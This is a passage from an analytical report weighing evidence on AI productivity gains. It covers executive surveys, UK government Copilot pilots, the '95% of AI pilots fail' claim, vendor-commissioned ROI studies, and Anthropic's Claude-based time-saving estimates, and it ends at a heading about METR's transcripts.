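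The answers are also approximate because executives chose from ranges. The researchers mostly used the midpoint, so "increased somewhat (1 to 5%)" counted as 3% and "little to no change" counted as zero. If a CFO thinks that output per worker rose by 1.1% and revenue by 0.9%, the reported gain becomes 3% and the implied gain zero, even though the two estimates are almost the same. However, reported gains still exceeded implied ones when the researchers converted the ranges in other ways, and they were higher in every major sector, so rounding probably explains only part of the difference.

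Another limitation is that the implied gain includes only benefits that affect revenue or headcount. If a firm uses AI to answer customers' questions more accurately and charges the same price, its implied gain is zero. This may help explain which firms had the largest implied gains. Among firms that had invested in AI, implied gains for 2025 were about 0.8 percentage points higher at those that considered product development an important reason for investing. The difference was similar when the reason was reaching or serving customers better, but there was no clear difference when it was cutting costs. The calculation also leaves out what the firm paid for AI.

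### Delayed revenue or optimism

Baslandze and colleagues think the difference is probably mainly due to a delay in revenue. Staff may already be doing some tasks faster while the firm is still spending time on experiments and training, as in the early part of a productivity J-curve. A better product may not sell until the following year. The researchers also suggest that executives count workflow or quality improvements as productivity before the firm earns anything from them.

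The best evidence for a delay is that the gains executives reported for 2025 closely match the implied gains for 2026. Both averaged 1.8%, and they were close in all four sectors the researchers compared. But the 2026 figure is a forecast by the same executives in the same survey, so a CFO who is too optimistic about AI could overestimate both this year's output and next year's revenue.

The executives also expected AI to raise output per worker by about 3% in 2026, so the reported gain would still exceed the implied one by about 1.2 percentage points. This gap is equally consistent with a delay, since revenue will keep lagging as long as the gains keep growing, and with executives overestimating the gain by the same amount every year.

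John Graham, one of the researchers, told Estrada that CFOs might be "just optimistic about all the potential", though he thought timing mattered more. The gain could also be real but never bring in revenue if staff do not use the saved time for extra work or if competition lowers prices.

Company accounts for 2026 and 2027 could help show whether revenue is delayed or executives were too optimistic. If revenue is delayed, firms that reported large gains in 2025 should later increase their revenue per worker faster than similar firms that reported none, whereas optimism alone should produce little difference. Repeating the survey would be a weaker test, because executives could be just as optimistic when they estimate how much of their 2026 revenue came from AI.

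The comparison would need many firms because revenue per worker also changes for other reasons. Suppose AI raised revenue per worker by 3% at firms that reported a gain and had no effect elsewhere, and that its growth otherwise varied between firms with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Researchers would need about 700 firms in each group, or nearly twice as many as answered the survey, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

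Direct measures of output would give an answer sooner. An insurer could check whether each employee settled more claims in 2025, after adjusting for difficulty and errors. If so, the gain was real, but it may or may not bring in revenue. If employees settled the same number of claims equally well, the executive was probably too optimistic.

A company has to decide what to spend before these data exist. Graham advises estimating the value of AI over several years and being much more cautious if the firm can't show a benefit within three or four.

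### Sales per employee in four countries

A larger survey found much smaller effects. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Central banks ran the surveys in the first three countries, and a university ran the Australian one. In the American and British surveys, staff recruited executives by phone, confirmed who they were and did not pay them. This avoids a serious problem with paid online surveys, where many respondents may be pretending to be executives.

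Yotzov and colleagues asked executives how AI had affected the volume of sales per employee over the past three years. On average, 89% said it had made no difference. They counted a small effect (less than 5% in either direction) as 2.5% and a large one as 7.5%, which gave an average gain of 0.29% over the whole three years. Australia had the highest average, at 0.49%.

The same executives were more hopeful about the next three years, expecting an average gain of 1.4%. The figure was 2.3% in the United States, 1.9% in Britain and 0.9% in both Germany and Australia. Sixty percent of executives expected no effect, 25% a small gain and 12% a gain of more than 5%. The average depends heavily on the size of the gains this last group expected. If they expected 7.5% on average, they contribute about 0.9 percentage points of the 1.4%. If they expected 10%, the overall figure would be about 1.7%.

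Yotzov and colleagues trust these forecasts partly because executives in their surveys have predicted ordinary sales growth well. In one comparison of about 36,000 forecasts with later results, firms that predicted 10 percentage points more growth than others grew by about 5 points more on average. This shows that executives know something about their firms' prospects. But they have less opportunity to learn from mistakes about AI, because they find out each year how accurate their sales forecasts were but never how much AI contributed.

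The past gains in this survey are hard to reconcile with those that Baslandze and colleagues found. American executives in the four-country survey reported an average gain of less than 0.3% over three years, while the mostly American CFOs reported 1.8% for 2025 alone. The Atlanta Fed helped run both surveys at nearly the same time. The answer options can't easily explain the difference. Executives in the four-country survey could report any gain below 5%, whereas the lowest positive option for the CFOs started at 1%, which should have made reports of small gains more common in the four-country survey.

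The wording of the questions is a more likely explanation. A question about sales per employee directs attention to the accounts, while "output per worker" may remind a CFO of reports that now take an afternoon instead of a day. The implied gain, which also depends on revenue, is 0.6%, much closer to the four-country result. The CFO survey also listed output per worker among possible AI effects, which may have encouraged respondents to look for improvements. Differences between the samples may matter too, since the CFO survey included some Duke University alumni in finance and technology.

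Yotzov and colleagues put the same questions to about 3,000 American employees in December 2025. The employees rated AI's benefit to their employers over the past three years higher than executives did. But they expected AI to raise sales per worker by 0.9% over the next three years, while American executives expected 2.3%.

The employees used AI for an average of about 1.8 hours a week. If it made them twice as fast during those hours, they would save 1.8 hours, or roughly 4% of a full working week. A typical employee with that level of use could not plausibly report gains as large as those in METR's survey, where many respondents regularly used coding agents.

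### Why the headline figures conflict

A survey by the consulting firm McKinsey found a wide difference between the personal and company-level gains that people attributed to AI. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports answers from 1,719 people at all levels of their organizations, surveyed in May and June. Of those who used AI in their own jobs, 80% said it had improved their productivity. But only 37% of respondents attributed any of their organization's operating profit to AI, about the same share as in 2025. Just 6% attributed at least 5% of operating profit to it and also described the value as significant.

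The headline figures from these surveys answer different questions:

| Respondents | What they estimated | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Technical workers | Speed on their tasks | 3 times (median) |
| Technical workers | Value of their work | 1.4 to 2 times (medians) |
| Financial executives | Output per worker, 2025 | +1.8% |
| Financial executives | Revenue and headcount, 2025 | +0.6% (implied) |
| Executives in four countries | Sales per employee, past three years | +0.29% |
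| Executives in four countries | Sales per employee, next three years | +1.4% |
| Workers and managers who use AI | Whether their own productivity improved | 80% yes |
| Workers and managers at all levels | Whether AI added to operating profit | 37% yes |

Most of these answers could be true of a single company. A company with sales of $100 million and an operating profit of $10 million might use AI to save $300,000 a year on outside contractors, after paying for the tools, while its sales and number of employees stay the same. Its chief executive would correctly tell Yotzov and colleagues that AI had not affected sales per employee. In McKinsey's survey, the same person would correctly say that AI had added to operating profit, since the saving is about 3% of that profit. Most of the staff might feel more productive, and a programmer who uses coding agents all day might report a threefold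 speed gain.

This example also shows how 37% of McKinsey's respondents could see some effect on profit while only about 11% of executives in the four-country survey saw one on sales per employee. Operating profit is usually a small fraction of sales, so a saving that is tiny relative to sales can be noticeable in profit. The respondents also differed. More than a third of McKinsey's worked for organizations with annual revenue of at least $1 billion, and some were individual contributors, who may not know what determines their employer's profit. McKinsey counted people, not firms, so the 37% is only a rough guide to the share of companies. McKinsey also advises companies on AI, so it stands to gain if they believe they need to reorganize to benefit from it.

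A company can learn very little about the size of AI's effect from a survey question that asks only whether there was one. The 80% of McKinsey's respondents who said that AI had improved their productivity could have become 1% faster or twice as fast. Similarly, when nine in ten executives see no effect, the remaining firms could still have large gains. In this case their gains were modest, since an average of 0.29% across all firms works out to about 2.6% for the 11% that reported any change.

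Headlines can also mix past gains with expected ones. In the four-country survey, the gain executives expect over the next three years is nearly five times the gain over the past three. They may be right to expect faster progress, because the tools are improving and firms are still learning to use them. But their forecasts are not independent evidence of faster progress. In McKinsey's surveys, far fewer respondents reported AI-related job losses in 2026 than had predicted them a year earlier.

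Some apparent disagreements come from different versions of the same study. In their February 2026 abstract, Yotzov and colleagues wrote that "over 80%" of firms had seen no effect on employment or productivity, but in the revised abstract they put the share at nine in ten. Baslandze and colleagues have also described a single survey in a working paper, a blog post and a later column, which a manager should not treat as three separate findings.

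Surveys tend to find larger gains than field experiments do. METR says the two are hard to compare because most of the experiments took place in 2024 or earlier and most of the relevant surveys in 2025 or later, when the tools were better. METR knows of only one study, its own first trial, that compared the perceived and measured gains of the same people on the same measure.

A company that surveys its own staff can avoid some of these problems. It can specify the period and the kind of output, and ask how large the gain was instead of whether there was one. It can also check the answers against what all of its staff produced, whereas METR had public work from only two of the seven people who made the most extreme claims.

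## Pilot projects inside organizations

A pilot is a limited, temporary deployment that helps an organization decide whether to adopt a tool more widely. It seems more relevant than an outside survey because it tests the tool on the organization's own staff and work. But many organizations judge a pilot by asking participants how much time they saved, and pilot conditions rarely match those of a full rollout.

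Participants in a pilot are often volunteers, who may benefit more than their colleagues would. Suppose a firm with 1,000 staff gives licences to 100 volunteers, who save 30 minutes a day each. If the other 900 would save only 10 minutes, a full rollout would save an average of 12, and licences would cost two and a half times as much per hour saved as in the pilot. The people who plan a pilot usually want it to succeed, and they may choose tasks that suit the tool and provide more training and help than the firm could afford for everyone. A firm that runs several pilots and expands the best-looking one also tends to pick one whose gains were overestimated.

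A short pilot can overstate or understate a tool's benefits. Novelty may inflate early use. At Britain's Department for Business and Trade, half of the licence holders used Microsoft 365 Copilot on October 8, 2024, early in a three-month pilot, but on an average working day 30% did. A pilot can also understate the benefits because people need time to learn a new tool and have little reason to change their habits for one they will lose when the pilot ends.

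### Two evaluations of Copilot in the UK government

That department was one of 12 organizations in a cross-government trial of Copilot, the same product that 66 large firms tested in the randomized trial described earlier. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) covers the whole trial, which gave licences to 20,000 government employees from September 30 to December 31, 2024. In a survey towards the end, 7,115 of them estimated their average daily saving by choosing from time bands, from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". The Government Digital Service used the midpoint of each band except the top one, which it counted as 60 minutes, and calculated an average saving of 26 minutes a day, or 13 working days a year.

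Only 17% of respondents noticed no clear time saving, and 82% did not want to go back to working without Copilot. But there was no comparison group, and respondents probably used the tool more than other licence holders. Only 2% of respondents had not used it at all, whereas about a fifth of licence holders did not use it in a typical 30-day period. If the people who skipped the survey saved no time, the average saving across all 20,000 licence holders would be about 9 minutes. That assumption is extreme, but the survey results don't rule it out.

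The Government Digital Service acknowledged other limits. Some licences arrived a month late, the festive period disrupted the final month, and support varied between departments, all of which may have reduced the benefit. However, getting people to use Copilot took substantial effort, which a wider rollout would have to repeat. The trial also could not establish how people spent the time they saved.

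People with an interest in the result mostly omitted these limits when they described it. In the UK Parliament written statement *AI in Government* (2025), a minister called the trial a "landmark" experiment with "a robust methodology". Microsoft, which sells Copilot, said the saving would deliver "a significant productivity boost when scaled across the public workforce".

The Department for Business and Trade ran its own, more detailed evaluation of its 1,000 licences, published as *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025). About 70% of the licences went to volunteers and 30% to a random sample of staff. Licence holders kept a diary for one week in November. For each task they did with Copilot, they recorded how long it took, how long they thought it would have taken without Copilot, whether they had used the output, and whether they would have done the task at all without a licence.

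These last two questions made a large difference. If someone had not used the output, or had done the task only because Copilot was available, the department counted the time spent as a loss.

| Task | Mean hours saved, as reported | Unused output counted as a loss | New tasks also counted as a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting documents | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Transcribing or summarizing meetings | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
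| Data analysis | 2.0 | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| Editing documents | 1.7 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Presentations | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Generating images | 1.5 | 0.3 | −0.5 |

Multiplying each task's average by its number of diary entries gives a total of about 1,390 hours saved before these adjustments and about 600 after them. The adjustments cut the total by more than half by removing the reported savings on new tasks and subtracting the time spent on them. This may go too far, because some new tasks are worth doing. Half an hour that an official spends on a useful research summary nobody would otherwise have written counts as half an hour lost.

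The remaining 600 hours come to about 24 minutes per working day for each of the 300 people whose diaries the department analyzed. This is close to the cross-government figure of 26, although the department warns against comparing its results with those of other departments. The two evaluations seem to differ more on the value of the time saved than on the amount. The Department for Business and Trade "did not find robust evidence" that the savings raised productivity. Some participants spent the time on more strategic work, while others took training or a lunchtime walk. Six colleagues without licences noticed no improvement in the work of those who had them.

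This is weak evidence that productivity stayed the same. The department said that productivity gains were not a key aim of the evaluation, so it had collected little data on them. It had no measurements from before the pilot, and only 32% of licence holders returned a usable diary. Volunteers were about twice as likely to return one as people given a licence at random. The two groups were similarly satisfied with Copilot, but only about 54 diaries came from the random group, too few to detect a modest difference.

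To check the diaries, researchers watched 11 people do set tasks with or without Copilot, and an analyst marked the results without knowing who had used it. People with Copilot summarized two reports in about 13 minutes instead of 42, and did it more accurately. They made slides in 11 minutes instead of 19, which would count as a 42% saving if only time were measured. But their slides scored 1.5 out of 5 for accuracy, while those made without Copilot scored 5. With Excel, Copilot users were both slower and less accurate. The department concluded that errors in self-reporting had only a small effect on its findings. That seems generous, because the results for two of the four tasks contradicted the diaries. However, each group had only two or three people, so differences in skill could explain much of the gap between them.

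### A pilot with a comparison group

The Department for Work and Pensions, another participant in the cross-government trial, later compared staff who had Copilot with staff who did not. Its report, *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026), uses surveys of 1,716 licence holders and 2,535 other staff from February and March 2025. Both groups reported how long they spent each day on eight routine tasks, such as writing emails and searching for information. After adjusting for differences between the groups, the department estimated that Copilot saved 19 minutes a day.

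Licences had gone to people who applied early or were nominated by colleagues, so users were far keener on AI than non-users. When the department adjusted for interest in AI, its estimate of the time saved rose from between 10 and 12 minutes to 19. The department suggests that keen people would spend longer on these tasks without Copilot, perhaps because they like to experiment. If so, the simpler comparison understates the benefit.

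This explanation is plausible, but people reported their initial interest only after months of using the tool, and those who liked Copilot may remember being more interested at the start than they were. The 95% interval was 17 to 22 minutes with adjustments and 7 to 12 minutes without any, so the two do not overlap. The choice of adjustments therefore creates more uncertainty than the number of people surveyed, and a larger survey of the same kind would not help.

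It is also unclear what the 19 minutes refers to. The department describes it as a daily saving across the eight tasks, but its estimates for the individual tasks range from 9 to 26 minutes, average 19 and add up to 155. The 19 minutes therefore appears to be an average per type of task. Adding up the eight estimates would imply a saving of more than two and a half hours a day, which is hard to believe when only 30% of users claimed to save more than one hour. A manager therefore can't assume that the 19 minutes is just a slightly smaller saving than the 26 minutes from the cross-government trial.

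Time spent is an imperfect measure of efficiency. It misses the gain when someone uses Copilot to write twice as many emails in the same time, and it shows a saving when someone just has fewer emails to write. All the outcomes were self-reported, and users answered the survey a few weeks before their licences were due to expire. The Department for Work and Pensions acknowledged that wanting to keep Copilot may have influenced users' answers. Comparing users with non-users cannot correct for any such bias, because only users had a licence to keep.

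### The claim that 95% of AI pilots fail

These evaluations may have made the tool look better than it was, but the best-known statistic about corporate pilots made AI look almost useless. It comes from *The GenAI Divide*, a July 2025 report from NANDA, a project at the MIT Media Lab, which led to headlines that 95% of company AI pilots were failing. According to Fortune's *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors* (2025), investors treated the report as an indictment of AI as a whole, although that was "not exactly what the research said".

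The NANDA researchers interviewed people at 52 organizations, collected 153 survey responses from business leaders and reviewed more than 300 public AI projects. The 95% figure covers only AI tools that firms built or bought for a specific task, not general chatbots such as ChatGPT. About 60% of organizations had investigated such tools, 20% had run a pilot and 5% had put one into successful use, so the other 95% includes the 80% that never ran a pilot.

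In *Is it worrying that 95% of AI enterprise projects fail?*, the software engineer Goedecke (2025) calculated a success rate of about 8% (5 / 60) among organizations that had investigated a tool. This rate still counts a firm as a failure if it looked into AI and sensibly decided against it. The podcast host Wiblin (2026) included only firms that had run a pilot, which gives 25% (5 / 20). His figure is closest to the pilot success rate described in the headlines, though it counts firms instead of pilots, and one firm may run several.

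Success also required a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit. Wiblin notes that the effect had to appear within six months, so a project that broke even, or was on course to pay off the following year, counted as a failure. The researchers relied on what users and executives said, not on company accounts, and cautioned that organizations might define success differently.

Futuriom's *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (2025) objects that the NANDA report never explains where the 95% figure came from. Goedecke and Wiblin think it rests on some or all of the 52 interviews, in which case the successful 5% would be two or three organizations. If it was three, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate would run from about 1% to 16%, even if the 52 were a random sample. Wiblin's more favorable figure is just as uncertain, since three successes among roughly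 ten firms with pilots are compatible with a true rate from 7% to 65%. Wiblin says that the findings point "in roughly the opposite direction" from the headline, but his other conclusion, that the study is too weak to teach us anything new about AI, is easier to defend.

The NANDA researchers also found that staff at over 90% of the companies regularly used general chatbots for work, but they discounted this because the tools mainly improve individual productivity, not profit. Wiblin replies that a competent firm should be able to turn more productive staff into higher profits. That is possible, but regular use does not show that the staff are more productive.

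Wiblin also points out that all four authors work on AI agents, and that the report recommends agent systems, including NANDA's own, as the remedy for failing projects. So the authors had an interest in the pessimistic figure too, because a low success rate for existing tools makes a new kind of tool look more necessary.

A 95% failure rate also would not show that pilots lose money, because it leaves out the size of the gains. A firm that runs 20 pilots at $50,000 each spends $1 million. If 19 come to nothing and one brings in $3 million after its other costs, the program returns 200%. Pilots are partly meant to let firms stop unsuccessful projects early. Nor is a 95% rate unusual according to Goedecke, who argues that large IT projects of every kind fail about that often and cites one study that put the rate at 98% for large, complex ones. The comparison is loose, because that study counted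 projects as failures if they ran late or over budget.

### What a pilot needs to record

The Department for Business and Trade gave about 300 licences to randomly chosen staff. It could have made this a randomized trial by measuring the same outcomes for a similar random sample without licences. A firm with more volunteers than licences can run a similar trial by drawing lots among the volunteers. This gives a fair estimate of the tool's effect on volunteers. To learn what would happen if everyone got the tool, the firm also needs to offer some licences at random to people who did not volunteer.

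Before it uses the result to decide on a wider rollout, the firm should have records of:

- output, errors and working time in both groups, before and during the pilot
- use by everyone who received a licence, including those who never opened the tool
- the time a sample of tasks took, including checking, and the quality of the results as marked by someone who does not know which ones involved AI
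- whether people used the AI's output, and whether they would have done the task without it
- what people did with the time they saved
- the cost of licences, training and technical support

Measuring output before the pilot also reduces the number of people the firm needs. Suppose monthly output varies between employees with a standard deviation of 30% of the average. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 5% gain at the usual significance level, the firm would need about 565 people in each group. If employees' output in the month before the pilot has a correlation of 0.7 with their output during it, adjusting for the earlier output cuts the number to about 290 per group. Smaller firms may be able to detect only large effects, so they should not treat an unclear result as proof that the tool has no effect.

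The firm should decide in advance what size of gain would justify expansion, so that an enthusiastic sponsor cannot lower the threshold later. It can then give the tool to the comparison group with only as much training and help as it could provide to all its staff. If this group gains much less than the pilot group did, the pilot group's gains probably came partly from the extra support.

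## Claims made by AI vendors

A company that has not run a pilot may have little to go on except the vendor's figures. Vendors have a reason to publish favorable ones, but they hold usage data that nobody else can see, and many describe their methods in enough detail for a buyer to check. A figure's worth depends mostly on whether the vendor asked users for their opinions, timed them on a task, paid consultants to model a customer's return, or analyzed records of how people use the product.

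### User opinions presented as productivity

Microsoft used to advertise on its website that 67% of Microsoft 365 Copilot users say they are more productive after 6 weeks, rising to 70% after 10 weeks and 75% after longer use. The National Advertising Division (2025), which reviews advertisements as part of the American advertising industry's system of self-regulation, examined this claim on its own initiative. It also asked about five others:

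- everyday tasks completed 29% faster
- first drafts written 43% faster
- "Daily Time Saved: 420 hours"
- 71% of users saying that Copilot saves them time on mundane tasks
- a projected return of 112% to 457% over three years

Microsoft based the 67%, 70% and 75% figures on a survey of 885 business users, who rated their agreement with statements about Copilot's benefits on a five-point scale. The National Advertising Division objected that this measured perceived productivity, and that people who know Copilot is meant to make them productive may be biased towards saying it does. Microsoft replied that people have to perceive a benefit before they will use the tool and gain from it, which may be true but doesn't make the perception accurate. The division acknowledged that the advertisement used the word "say" to describe users' productivity gains, but decided that this could not offset the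 specific percentages and time periods, which made the claim look like an objective result. The division recommended that Microsoft drop the claim or disclose its basis.

This was fairly strict, since a careful reader could tell that the claim reported opinions. But even that reader might conclude from the rising percentages that Copilot's benefits grow with practice. The survey compared people who had used Copilot for different lengths of time, so the percentages could also have risen because dissatisfied users stopped using it. If 67 of 100 new users feel more productive and 11 of the other 33 stop using the tool, the share among those who remain is about 75%, although nobody has changed their mind.

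Microsoft disagreed with the conclusions about its phrasing but said it would follow the recommendations. It had already removed the other five claims, "in the ordinary course of business", and promised not to bring them back. The division therefore did not judge those claims on their merits, so the case is not evidence that they were false. The division found that Microsoft had reasonable support for its claims that Copilot can summarize documents and draft text.

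Vendors still publish self-reported gains. According to The Mainstream's *Rising ChatGPT Enterprise adoption reveals a productivity gap*, 75% of the 9,000 employees surveyed for a 2025 report on ChatGPT Enterprise said AI improved the speed or quality of their work. Such surveys can show a buyer whether staff are likely to welcome a tool and keep using it, but not how much more they will produce.

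### GitHub's experiment with one programming task

*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023) describes an experiment that GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary, ran with Microsoft economists in May and June 2022, just before GitHub Copilot went on general sale. They hired 95 freelance programmers through Upwork, mostly from India and Pakistan, and randomly gave 45 of them Copilot. All the programmers had to write an HTTP server (a program that answers requests for web pages) in JavaScript. Twelve automated tests determined when each program worked, and programmers who finished sooner earned more.

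Thirty-five people in each group finished. Those with Copilot took 71 minutes on average and the others took 161, a reduction of 55.8%. The 95% confidence interval runs from 21% to 89%, so Copilot could have made people anywhere from 1.3 to 9 times as fast.

Random assignment and automatic timing make this much stronger evidence than an opinion survey, but only for this task. The programmers started from a small template and could run tests to check whether they were done. Developers who maintain a large, old program rarely have either advantage. The paper acknowledges that gains may differ across tasks and programming languages, and that it did not examine code quality.

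Participants also estimated Copilot's effect, and this time they guessed too low. The average estimate was a 35% productivity gain in both groups, although the comparison group had never used Copilot and had only watched a one-minute video about it. The people who had just used the tool for an hour were therefore no more accurate on average. This suggests that participants relied on a general impression of the tool, which could be too high or too low.

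GitHub's *Research*, a blog post from September 2022, first announced that developers completed a task 55% faster with GitHub Copilot, and it described the task and gave the number of participants and the confidence interval. In June 2023, GitHub's *The economic impact of the AI-powered developer lifecycle* left out these details and said only that "developers completed tasks 55% faster with GitHub Copilot". That post also assumed a 30% productivity gain for the 45 million professional developers GitHub expected worldwide in 2030. It equated this gain with 15 million extra developers, although 30% of 45 million is 13.5 million, and predicted a boost to global GDP of more than $1.5 trillion. Michels and colleagues call the 55% figure "canonical" and note that most of the literature on AI coding productivity now cites it.

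Cutting the time by 55.8% would let someone complete 126% more tasks in the same hours. When Cui and colleagues analyzed trials of the same product inside three companies, they estimated that developers who adopted it completed 26% more tasks. The two studies measured different things, but a buyer who had budgeted for a 126% increase would probably have been badly disappointed. A short experiment by the seller can show that a tool can speed up a certain kind of task, but not how much of a developer's week consists of such tasks.

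### Commissioned return-on-investment studies

Few customers publish what they gained from an AI product, so vendors pay consultants to estimate it. The research firm Forrester sells a standard version called a Total Economic Impact study. Microsoft commissioned one on Microsoft 365 Copilot, for which Forrester (2025) interviewed 16 decision-makers at 12 organizations and surveyed 367 people with experience of the product. Forrester combined their answers into an imaginary "composite" company with 25,000 employees and annual revenue of $6.25 billion. This company buys 3,000 licences in the first year and has 10,000 by the third. Forrester calculated that the company would gain $36.8 million and spend $17.1 million over three years, a return of 116%.

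About half of the benefit is saved time. Forrester assumed that each user saves nine hours a month, that an hour costs the company $38, and that employees turn half of the saved time into useful work. It left out staff in sales, marketing and customer service, presumably because it counted their contribution as extra sales. In the third year that leaves 6,700 users:

6,700 users × 9 hours × 12 months × $38 × 50% = $13.7 million

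The nine hours came from the interviews and survey. They amount to about 26 minutes per working day, the same saving that British officials reported in the cross-government Copilot trial. Both estimates depend on how much time people believe they saved. Forrester uses the 50% as a standard figure in these studies and did not measure it at Copilot's customers.

Another 40% of the benefit is profit on extra sales. Forrester assumed that by the third year Copilot would bring in 2.7% more sales opportunities, help the company win 20.5% of them instead of 20%, and raise revenue from existing customers by 1%. Together these add about 2.5% to revenue, although only two employees in five have a licence. Executives in the four-country survey by Yotzov and colleagues thought that AI of all kinds had raised sales per employee by an average of 0.29% over three years.

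Because Forrester published its inputs, anyone can see what happens when they change:

| Assumptions | Three-year return |
|---|---|
| Forrester's own | 116% |
| No extra sales, but sales, marketing and service staff save time like everyone else | 83% |
| The same, with 4.5 hours saved per month instead of nine | 1% |
| No extra sales, nine hours saved, and no benefit at all from sales, marketing and service staff | 23% |

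The return therefore depends heavily on the hours saved. Halving the share of saved time that becomes useful work would have nearly the same effect as halving the hours.

Forrester reduced the benefits by 10% to 15% and raised the costs by 5% to 10% to allow for risk. These adjustments are small compared with the uncertainty about hours saved, and they may not correct for how the interviewed customers were chosen. Microsoft supplied their names, and a vendor is unlikely to suggest a customer that has cancelled its licences. The study does cover costs thoroughly, however. Training and the time people spend learning the tool cost the composite company $6.9 million, more than the $5.7 million for licences. Forrester also makes no claim about what other organizations would gain and strongly advises readers to use their own estimates.

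Such caveats often disappear when others repeat the results. For an earlier study of Copilot in smaller firms, Forrester (2024) interviewed 12 people at seven organizations that were piloting or testing the product, and surveyed people at organizations "using or considering" generative AI. Some of the answers reported in Redmond Channel Partner (2024) covered benefits that respondents had "experienced or expected". The projected return ranged from 132% to 353%, and Corsica Technologies' *Microsoft 365 Copilot ROI* explains that the top figure is a ceiling under favorable conditions. But EPC Group's *Microsoft Copilot ROI Calculator for Enterprise* lists 353% under "Key Facts" as a "Forrester-validated" return.

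Vendors buy these studies to help them sell. Forrester (2022) produced one about its own studies, based on interviews with eight vendors that had bought them. Forrester credited the studies with 60% more sales leads in the first six months and a return of 134%. One vendor's head of marketing had wanted "more ammunition" for salespeople whose customers objected to the price. A vendor has little reason to publicize a study that finds a loss, so the published returns are probably higher than the average across all the products that consultants could have studied.

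Forrester's research for its own readers is less upbeat. *Three Years Into GenAI, Enterprises Are Still Chasing Its True Transformative Value* (2026) reports that most enterprises are struggling to turn AI spending into measurable impact, and mentions "marginal productivity gains". This report and the commissioned studies could both be right if the customers in those studies are unusually successful.

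The inputs that matter most differ between products. Forrester's *The Total Economic Impact™ Of Microsoft’s Agentic AI Solutions* (2026) puts the return at 120% for a composite company, whose largest benefit is $16.2 million saved on outside services and software. A buyer with few contractors to replace would gain much less. Companies can still use these studies as a list of costs and benefits to consider if they replace the numbers with their own.

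### Estimates from usage logs

Vendors can see who uses their products, how often and for what, at a scale no outside researcher can match, but these records contain little about customers' results. In August 2026 OpenAI published a report on how businesses use ChatGPT. *OpenAI’s 69-page report on ChatGPT enterprise adoption doesn’t address the biggest question* (Forlini, 2026) points out that the report did not measure those businesses' return on investment. The report did find that, after adjusting for other factors, revenue per employee had no meaningful link with how heavily employees used ChatGPT.

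The revenue figures dated from before the employees started using ChatGPT, so the finding is not evidence that ChatGPT fails to raise revenue. It shows only that companies with high revenue per employee did not go on to use ChatGPT more intensively than others. Forlini's article originally got the timing wrong and later corrected it. Forlini also noticed a footnote disclosing that OpenAI had paid the report's two academic authors as contractors.

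Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), by Tamkin and McCrory, tries to get from usage to productivity by asking an AI model how long the work would have taken without AI. The method has five steps:

1. Anthropic samples 100,000 conversations from Claude.ai, its chatbot.
2. Claude reads each conversation and estimates how many hours a competent professional would need to do the work without AI, and how many minutes the user spent doing it with Claude.
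3. Anthropic sorts the conversations into the tasks listed in O*NET, a US database of what each occupation involves, and takes the median times for each task.
4. It calculates the share of time saved. For developing a curriculum, Claude's estimates were 4.5 hours without AI and 11 minutes with it, a saving of 96%.
5. It converts each task's speed-up to a logarithm, weights it by the task's share of the occupation's time (which Claude also estimates) and the occupation's share of all US wages, and adds up the results. Tasks that do not appear in the sample count as zero.

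On average, Claude estimated that the work would take 1.4 hours without AI and that using Claude cut the time by about 80%. Anthropic calculated that this could add 1.8% a year to US labor productivity over a decade, if the whole economy adopted current models and those models did not improve. In METR's summary of the calculation, people regularly use Claude for about 11% of work, weighted by wages, and an 80% time saving makes them five times as fast, so the total gain is 0.11 × ln(5), or roughly 17%.

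Anthropic tested some of Claude's estimates against 1,000 software tasks with recorded completion times. Claude's ranking of the tasks by length had a correlation of 0.44 with the actual ranking, close to the 0.50 that developers achieved with much more information. This is impressive, but the test shows only whether Claude can tell long tasks from short ones, not how much time it saves. If Claude's estimates of the time without AI were all twice the true figure, the correlation would be the same, but the real saving would be 60% instead of 80%. Anthropic did find that Claude tended to overestimate. The test covered only software, and did not check Claude's estimates of how long users spent with the chatbot.

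Anthropic acknowledges many of the method's limits. Claude cannot see what users do after a conversation ends, including any checking or correcting. People may bring it the tasks where they expect it to help most, and randomized trials have usually found smaller savings. Anthropic also says that the 1.8% is not a prediction. Yet MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Real-World Data Shows Claude Boosting Productivity, Anthropic Says* presents the result in its headline as something the data "shows", and Gend's *ChatGPT, Claude and Productivity* calls it "field evidence", although no one timed the work behind these real conversations. Gend adds that Anthropic later lowered the 1.8% to about 1.0 percentage points a year to allow for tasks on which Claude is unreliable.

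### Why the estimate could be too low or too high

METR has two objections to Anthropic's estimate, which point in opposite directions. One is that Anthropic weights tasks by how people divided their time before AI, which would tend to make the estimate too low because people shift towards tasks that AI speeds up. The formula partly allows for this shift, because it assumes that people keep spending the same share of their time on each task and so get more of the faster ones done. It gives the correct value gain of 41% for METR's example of an engineer who spends half the day on pull requests and becomes twice as fast at them. But the figure would be too low if the engineer started spending most of the day on pull requests.

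The other objection is that each O*NET task covers many kinds of work, and people may use Claude only for those where it helps most. Suppose a translator spends two hours a week translating routine letters, which Claude makes five times as fast, and eight hours translating contracts, where it does not help. Only the letters appear in Anthropic's logs. If Anthropic applied their speed-up to all ten hours, it would calculate a saving of eight hours a week, when the translator saves 1.6. The logs would be even more misleading if the translator took on extra letters of little value because they were now so quick.

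METR thinks this upward bias is probably the larger of the two. Windfall Trust was not convinced by METR's examples. It argued that chatbots can translate or write a memo from start to finish, and that O*NET tasks are already too specific to need dividing further. However, one O*NET task that METR cites covers invoices, reports, memos, letters and financial statements, and a chatbot can help with some of these much more than others. Settling the question would require data on the work people do without Claude, which Anthropic's logs do not contain.

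### METR's study of its own transcripts

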